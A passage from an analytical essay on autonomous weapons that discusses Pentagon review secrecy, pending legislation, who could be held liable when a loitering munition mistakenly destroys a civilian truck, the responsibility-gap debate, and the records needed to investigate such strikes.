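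With no completed review to examine, the public cannot check whether officials apply the requirements rigorously. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes. Secrecy about a weapon's sensors is reasonable, because an enemy could use the details to deceive them. It is harder to justify withholding the number of weapons officials have approved or rejected, which would be of almost no use to an enemy and would show whether the review ever stops a weapon.

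Horowitz is not very worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That motive is a good reason to expect the military to be careful with weapons that might miss the enemy or hit American troops. It is a weaker reason to expect the same care with the civilian trucks, since the army loses much less when its software makes a mistake about them.

The most serious criticism concerns repeal, because the deputy secretary can replace the directive with a signature, and the department then has 30 days to brief Congress on the changes. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write rules for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. In June, the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the bill in its draft of the annual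 defence act. The House committee's version covered many of the same issues but left more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that innovation might overtake any policy within six months. This is a reason to keep technical test standards out of the statute, but the duty to hold a review and report its outcome would not become outdated in the same way. The Senate text also goes beyond the directive by requiring weapons to record the data and logic they use to select targets, and the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures and near misses.

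## A mistaken strike on a civilian truck: who can be held responsible

Reviews and tests make mistaken attacks rarer but cannot prevent them all. Suppose that, in a war between two states, an army sends loitering munitions to find rocket launchers, and one munition destroys a civilian truck and kills the driver. According to SIPRI (2022), it is undisputed that humans must remain responsible for such weapons. It is harder to say which human is responsible for the strike, and on what legal basis.

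A prosecutor could charge the commander who ordered the launch, or a superior who failed to control that commander. The driver's government could bring a claim against the state that launched the munition, and the driver's family could sue the manufacturer. Each case's chances depend on why the munition hit the truck. The commander may have known how often the software makes this mistake and still let the munition search a large area. The software may have had a fault that nobody foresaw, or the manufacturer may have hidden poor test results.

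| Route | Commander knew the error rate | Unforeseen fault | Hidden test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting the person at fault | Possible where recklessness is enough, doubtful at the International Criminal Court | Fails | Fails against the commander; a manager could face fraud charges |
| Prosecuting a superior | Only if the launch was itself a crime | Fails | Fails |
| Claim against the state | Strong, if a court can hear it | Weak if the army tested properly | Depends on whether the army should have found out |
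| Suing the manufacturer | Weak | Possible, unless the court refuses battlefield claims | Strongest, with the same obstacle |

### The commander knew the error rate

The commander has read that the software mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher in 0.2% of scans, but still approves the four-hour search of an area with 50 trucks. The search has a 91% chance of at least one mistaken attack.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 25 covers people who order a crime as well as those who commit it, so the commander's distance from the truck is no defence. Prosecution would be difficult, however, because Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course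 of events". This commander meant to hit launchers, so the prosecutor would have to prove awareness. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeal judges ruled in 2014 that the phrase requires virtual certainty.

A 91% chance of attacking a civilian truck is probably not enough to convict a commander. An eight-hour search of the same area would raise the chance to 99%, which might be enough. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, and a defence lawyer would point out that if the software always confuses the same few trucks, the chance falls to about 10%. It is hard to see why a commander who accepts a 91% chance of attacking a civilian truck should go free because the attack was not certain.

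The prosecutor could instead charge the commander with launching an attack knowing that it would cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. This charge would also be difficult to establish, because the ICC's rules require proof that the commander personally judged the harm to be excessive, and many officers would accept the loss of two or three trucks to destroy a launcher that was firing at a city.

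Other courts may require less. Additional Protocol I treats certain attacks on civilians as grave breaches if someone commits them "wilfully", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that the word includes recklessness. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason, which describes this commander fairly well.

Lawyers had a similar argument about a real strike on 28 February 2026, when an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. The strike killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, discussed how the attackers did not know that the Guard's navy had stopped using the building years earlier, and noted that not every violation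 of the law of war is a war crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argued that the strike may still be criminal if it resulted from recklessness. A Tomahawk flies to a place people have chosen, so investigators can ask who chose it and when they last checked it. No person chose the truck as a target, so investigators could ask the commander only about the decision to launch.

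Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a colonel can be guilty of crimes by forces under the colonel's effective control if the colonel knew or "should have known" about them and failed to prevent, punish or report them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but the prosecutor must first prove that a subordinate committed a crime. The munition cannot commit one, because it has no intentions. If the commander's recklessness is not a crime under the Statute, the colonel is not guilty of failing to prevent it. Article 28 would help the prosecutor if the launch was criminal, for example because the commander repeated the eight-hour search every day while the colonel read reports of burnt trucks and did nothing.

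A claim against the state is much easier to prove. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the driver's government would need to show only that the army broke a rule, and usually would not have to prove what anyone intended. It could argue that the army failed to take feasible precautions, such as flying shorter missions over smaller areas and checking for traffic before each one. The ICRC holds that commanders must make sure that any strike an autonomous weapon might carry out would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. A commander who expected to hit two trucks did not meet that standard. The army could reply that no weapon is perfectly accurate and that the law tolerates some incidental harm. But this harm was not incidental in the usual sense, because the munition attacked the truck itself.

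The claimant's main problem is finding a court. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, and the family cannot bring a case there. In 2012 the court ruled that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity from lawsuits over what German forces did in the Second World War, so the courts of the driver's own country would probably not hear the claim.

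The attacking state's courts may not hold anyone responsible either. In September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers, killing dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed the criminal case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were present. Germany's highest civil court rejected the families' compensation claims in 2016. The government had paid families $5,000 each without accepting liability. In the case of the civilian truck, the driver's family might not get much more.

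In this version, the family would be unlikely to win a claim against the manufacturer, because it disclosed the error rate and the munition worked as promised.

### A fault that nobody foresaw

Now suppose that the army tested the munition thoroughly and planned a short search of a small area. Low sun on a wet tarpaulin, a combination that no tester had tried, makes the software misidentify the truck as a launcher.

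A criminal case fails because nobody knew the munition would attack a civilian. No subordinate committed a crime, so there is no case against a superior either. This seems right, since punishing someone for a fault that nobody could have found would not make future commanders more careful.

The army would still have to show that the fault was unforeseen. Before Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles. If an engineer reported the problem with tarpaulins and a manager ignored the report, somebody was at least negligent.

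The driver's government would have to identify a feasible precaution that the army failed to take, such as testing the weapon in low sun. If the army had taken every feasible precaution, many lawyers would say that it made a reasonable mistake and broke no rule, so its state owes no compensation.

A claim against the manufacturer is more promising. Many countries make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody was negligent. The family would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the attack. Military suppliers have extra protection in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a supplier is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier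 knew about. If the contract set a maximum error rate of 0.2% and the munition misidentified wet trucks far more often, the company could have trouble showing that the munition met the specifications.

However, a court may refuse to consider the defect. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' relatives sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It reasoned that neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of care to people the forces target in combat, even by mistake. A judge who followed that decision would dismiss the claim over the truck. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian families $61.8 million, without admitting liability, but only because Iran had taken their case to the International Court of Justice.

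### The manufacturer hid the test results

In the last version, the company's own tests showed a false match in 1% of scans, but it told the army the rate was 0.2%. The commander chose the half-hour search of ten square kilometres and believed that the chance of a mistaken attack was 3%. The chance over the same 15 scans was 14% at the true error rate.

The commander is innocent, and the manager who changed the figure is more to blame than anyone in the other versions, but the ICC could hardly convict the manager. The Rome Statute punishes those who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The commander committed no crime for the manager to assist, and the manager's purpose was to win a contract. The ICC cannot try the company either, because the court has jurisdiction only over people.

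National prosecutors could bring the simpler charge of fraud. They would have to prove that the manager knew the figure was false and meant the army to rely on it. They would need the company's files, as they would to prove that a designer had an unlawful purpose, but two different numbers in two reports are easier to interpret than a designer's intentions. A fraud conviction would punish the manager for deceiving the army, not for the driver's death, but some countries might also allow a charge of manslaughter by gross negligence.

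A private supplier's deceit is not in itself an act of the state, so the driver's government would have to show that the army should have discovered the true rate of false matches. A test of 1,500 scans would have produced about 15 false matches, while the company's figure implied three. The army would have noticed that difference if it had run such a test, and it could hardly claim to have taken all feasible precautions without one.

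The family's case against the manufacturer is strongest if the company concealed a danger, because it then cannot meet the third condition in *Boyle*. The reasoning in *Koohi* could still defeat the claim. The army would not face that obstacle if it sued for breach of contract. American law also lets the government recover three times its losses from a supplier that defrauded it, but the driver's family would not automatically receive any of the money the government recovered.

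### Whether autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its manufacturer can do neither. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

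Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If the programmers disclosed the weapon's limits, it would be unfair to blame them for what the weapon did. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the commander who launched it. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (2015), mainly because of legal obstacles like those the truck driver's family would face.

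One reply is that wars already cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. In August 2021, American forces tracked a white car through Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver for an Islamic State bomber and killed ten civilians with a drone strike. An Air Force investigation found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody, even though people had selected the car, watched it and decided to fire. The lack of anyone to blame is therefore not a reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular. But one could also conclude that the existing system excuses too much.

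Another reply is that the state remains liable even if no individual is guilty. This is correct in law and answers the complaint that nobody is responsible. It helps the family less in practice, because they depend on their own government to bring the claim and on the other government to accept a court's jurisdiction.

The best reply is that commanders are to blame for the decision to launch. A commander who releases munitions over a busy road can be to blame without knowing which truck they will attack, just as a drunk driver can be to blame without knowing which pedestrian the car will hit. If the commander knew that the software was unpredictable, using it there was reckless. If everyone had good reason to think it was reliable, the strike was an accident, like one caused by a shell with a faulty fuse. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that meaningful responsibility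 is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong, because people who knowingly give up control are responsible for that decision.

A commander who recklessly used an autonomous weapon would probably escape conviction under the Rome Statute because of how states defined war crimes. The same definitions would also protect a gunner who shelled a village without checking who lived there. States could close this gap for every weapon by making reckless attacks a crime.

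The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing when many people each make a small mistake. Several people's mistakes led to the Tornado shootdown, but probably none was a crime. Weapons that rely on software involve even more people, including those who label the training images and those who approve updates.

*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* argues that existing kinds of accountability do not cover such cases, and proposes "imputed accountability" to identify who ought to answer for them. An army could apply this by naming one officer per mission to answer for whatever the munitions do. Navies already do something like this when they hold a captain answerable for a collision that happened while the captain slept. An officer who accepts the post on those terms can fairly lose it after a bad strike, but imprisoning the officer for other people's mistakes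 would be unfair.

### Crootof's proposal of "war torts"

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that governments should rely less on criminal law, because few accidents with autonomous weapons will involve the deliberate wrongdoing that war crimes require. A tort is a wrong for which a victim can claim damages, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Crootof proposed that states should have to pay when their weapons cause serious violations of humanitarian law, even if no individual is guilty. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, so it would also cover a driver who died because of an unforeseen fault.

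Such payments would give armies a reason to choose shorter missions and buy better software. If a state had to pay $200,000 for each truck, the four-hour search would cost it about $470,000 on average, and the half-hour search of the smaller area about $6,000. However, a rocket launcher can cost several million dollars, so a rich army might simply pay for the trucks. The payments would therefore have to supplement limits on time and area.

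If states had to pay for harm only when autonomous weapons caused it, an army might switch to a less accurate weapon to avoid paying. Crootof's later version avoids this problem because it covers all weapons. Human Rights Watch correctly objected in 2015 that compensation without fault does not assign blame, but the families near Kunduz received little money and no finding of blame.

The main obstacle is political, because states that expect to launch many munitions have little reason to create a body to decide the claims. The United Nations did set up a commission that paid about $52 billion for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but the Security Council imposed it on a defeated country.

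### The responsibility paragraphs in the 2026 elements

The December 2025 GGE on LAWS text, with which the expert group began its final year, has five paragraphs on responsibility. None of them mentions compensation, which was also not among the additions the ICRC requested in August.

Three of the paragraphs mostly restate existing law. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, as the 2019 guiding principles had already established. States must ensure individual accountability, in part by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. They must also prevent and suppress violations committed by people under their jurisdiction or on territory under their jurisdiction. These paragraphs would not change what a prosecutor has to prove, so the ICC position of the commander who knew the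 error rate would stay the same. They would not clearly cover the dishonest manager either, since lying about test results is not in itself a violation of humanitarian law.

The fourth paragraph says that states "should" provide instructions, interfaces that people can understand, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The training would also make it easier to hold people responsible, because an officer who has been taught the munition's error rate cannot easily claim ignorance. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained a change to the wording on command and control in September by saying that people who control a weapon may not belong to the broader chain of command. A supplier's engineer who adjusts the software during a war might be one of them.

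The last paragraph would oblige states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, and for taking appropriate action. An army that quickly decides the strike on the truck was a technical accident could conclude that there was no violation to investigate, but it cannot know this without an investigation. A safer rule would require an inquiry whenever an autonomous weapon attacks something its users did not intend to attack.

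Delegates disagreed about the word "internal". Ukraine argued on 2 September that the duties to suppress and investigate violations were not only a state's internal matter. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru would have accepted "effective mechanisms" without "internal", while Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry out the duty. The IHLYI, a non-governmental group, asked states to consider the responsibility of individual developers and to make it easier for victims to sue for full reparation.

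The chair shortened the paragraph the next day. According to a United Nations transcript, he said it now contained only what was essential, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He later listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the elements the group had adopted.

An army has the experts to investigate its own strike and can protect secrets, but it also has a stake in the result, because it may find that it owes compensation or should never have approved the weapon. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which states created under Additional Protocol I, could help. However, it generally needs the consent of the states involved, and governments have hardly ever used it. An instrument on autonomous weapons could require states to give that consent in advance for strikes that kill civilians. Türkiye's statement before the adoption suggests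 that some governments might object. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, and outside investigators might need both.

### Records of a strike

Without the right records, investigators cannot tell whether the commander was reckless, the software had an unknown fault or the manufacturer lied, because the burnt truck looks the same in each case.

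| Route | Records needed | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting the commander | The error rate in the briefing, the estimate of civilian traffic, the time and area limits, the launch order | The army |
| Prosecuting a superior | Reports of earlier mistakes, and what the superior did about them | The army |
| Claim against the state | The same mission records, sensor images, the army's tests and its legal review | The army and the defence ministry |
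| Suing the manufacturer | Internal test results, fault reports, the software version, and what the company told the army | Mostly the company |

On 2 September, Utrecht University, an observer, proposed adding that states should keep records, "such as operational logs", that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. It described traceability as perhaps the least represented of the disputed technical concepts in the draft, and thought it would be most useful in the paragraph on investigations. The group later cut the term "traceability", but Utrecht's sentence would have preserved the idea.

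A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, along with any log on board, so it would have to transmit the image that triggered the attack, the match score and its position before the dive. Enemy jamming could block the transmission, so the army should also keep a copy of the software and settings it loaded before launch. If the image survives, engineers can run it through the same version of the software to see whether the mistake recurs. If it does, they can test similar trucks to find out how common the fault is. If the image is lost, they can still test that version on photographs of the same model of truck.

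The saved copy of the software must be the version used in the strike, because a supplier that updates its software every month may have replaced that version before the investigation starts. The army should keep a copy as well as the company, because a manager who hid test results might also alter the software afterwards. A body outside the army should hold a sealed copy of the mission settings and the launch order, so that a commander who set a four-hour limit cannot later change the record to half an hour.
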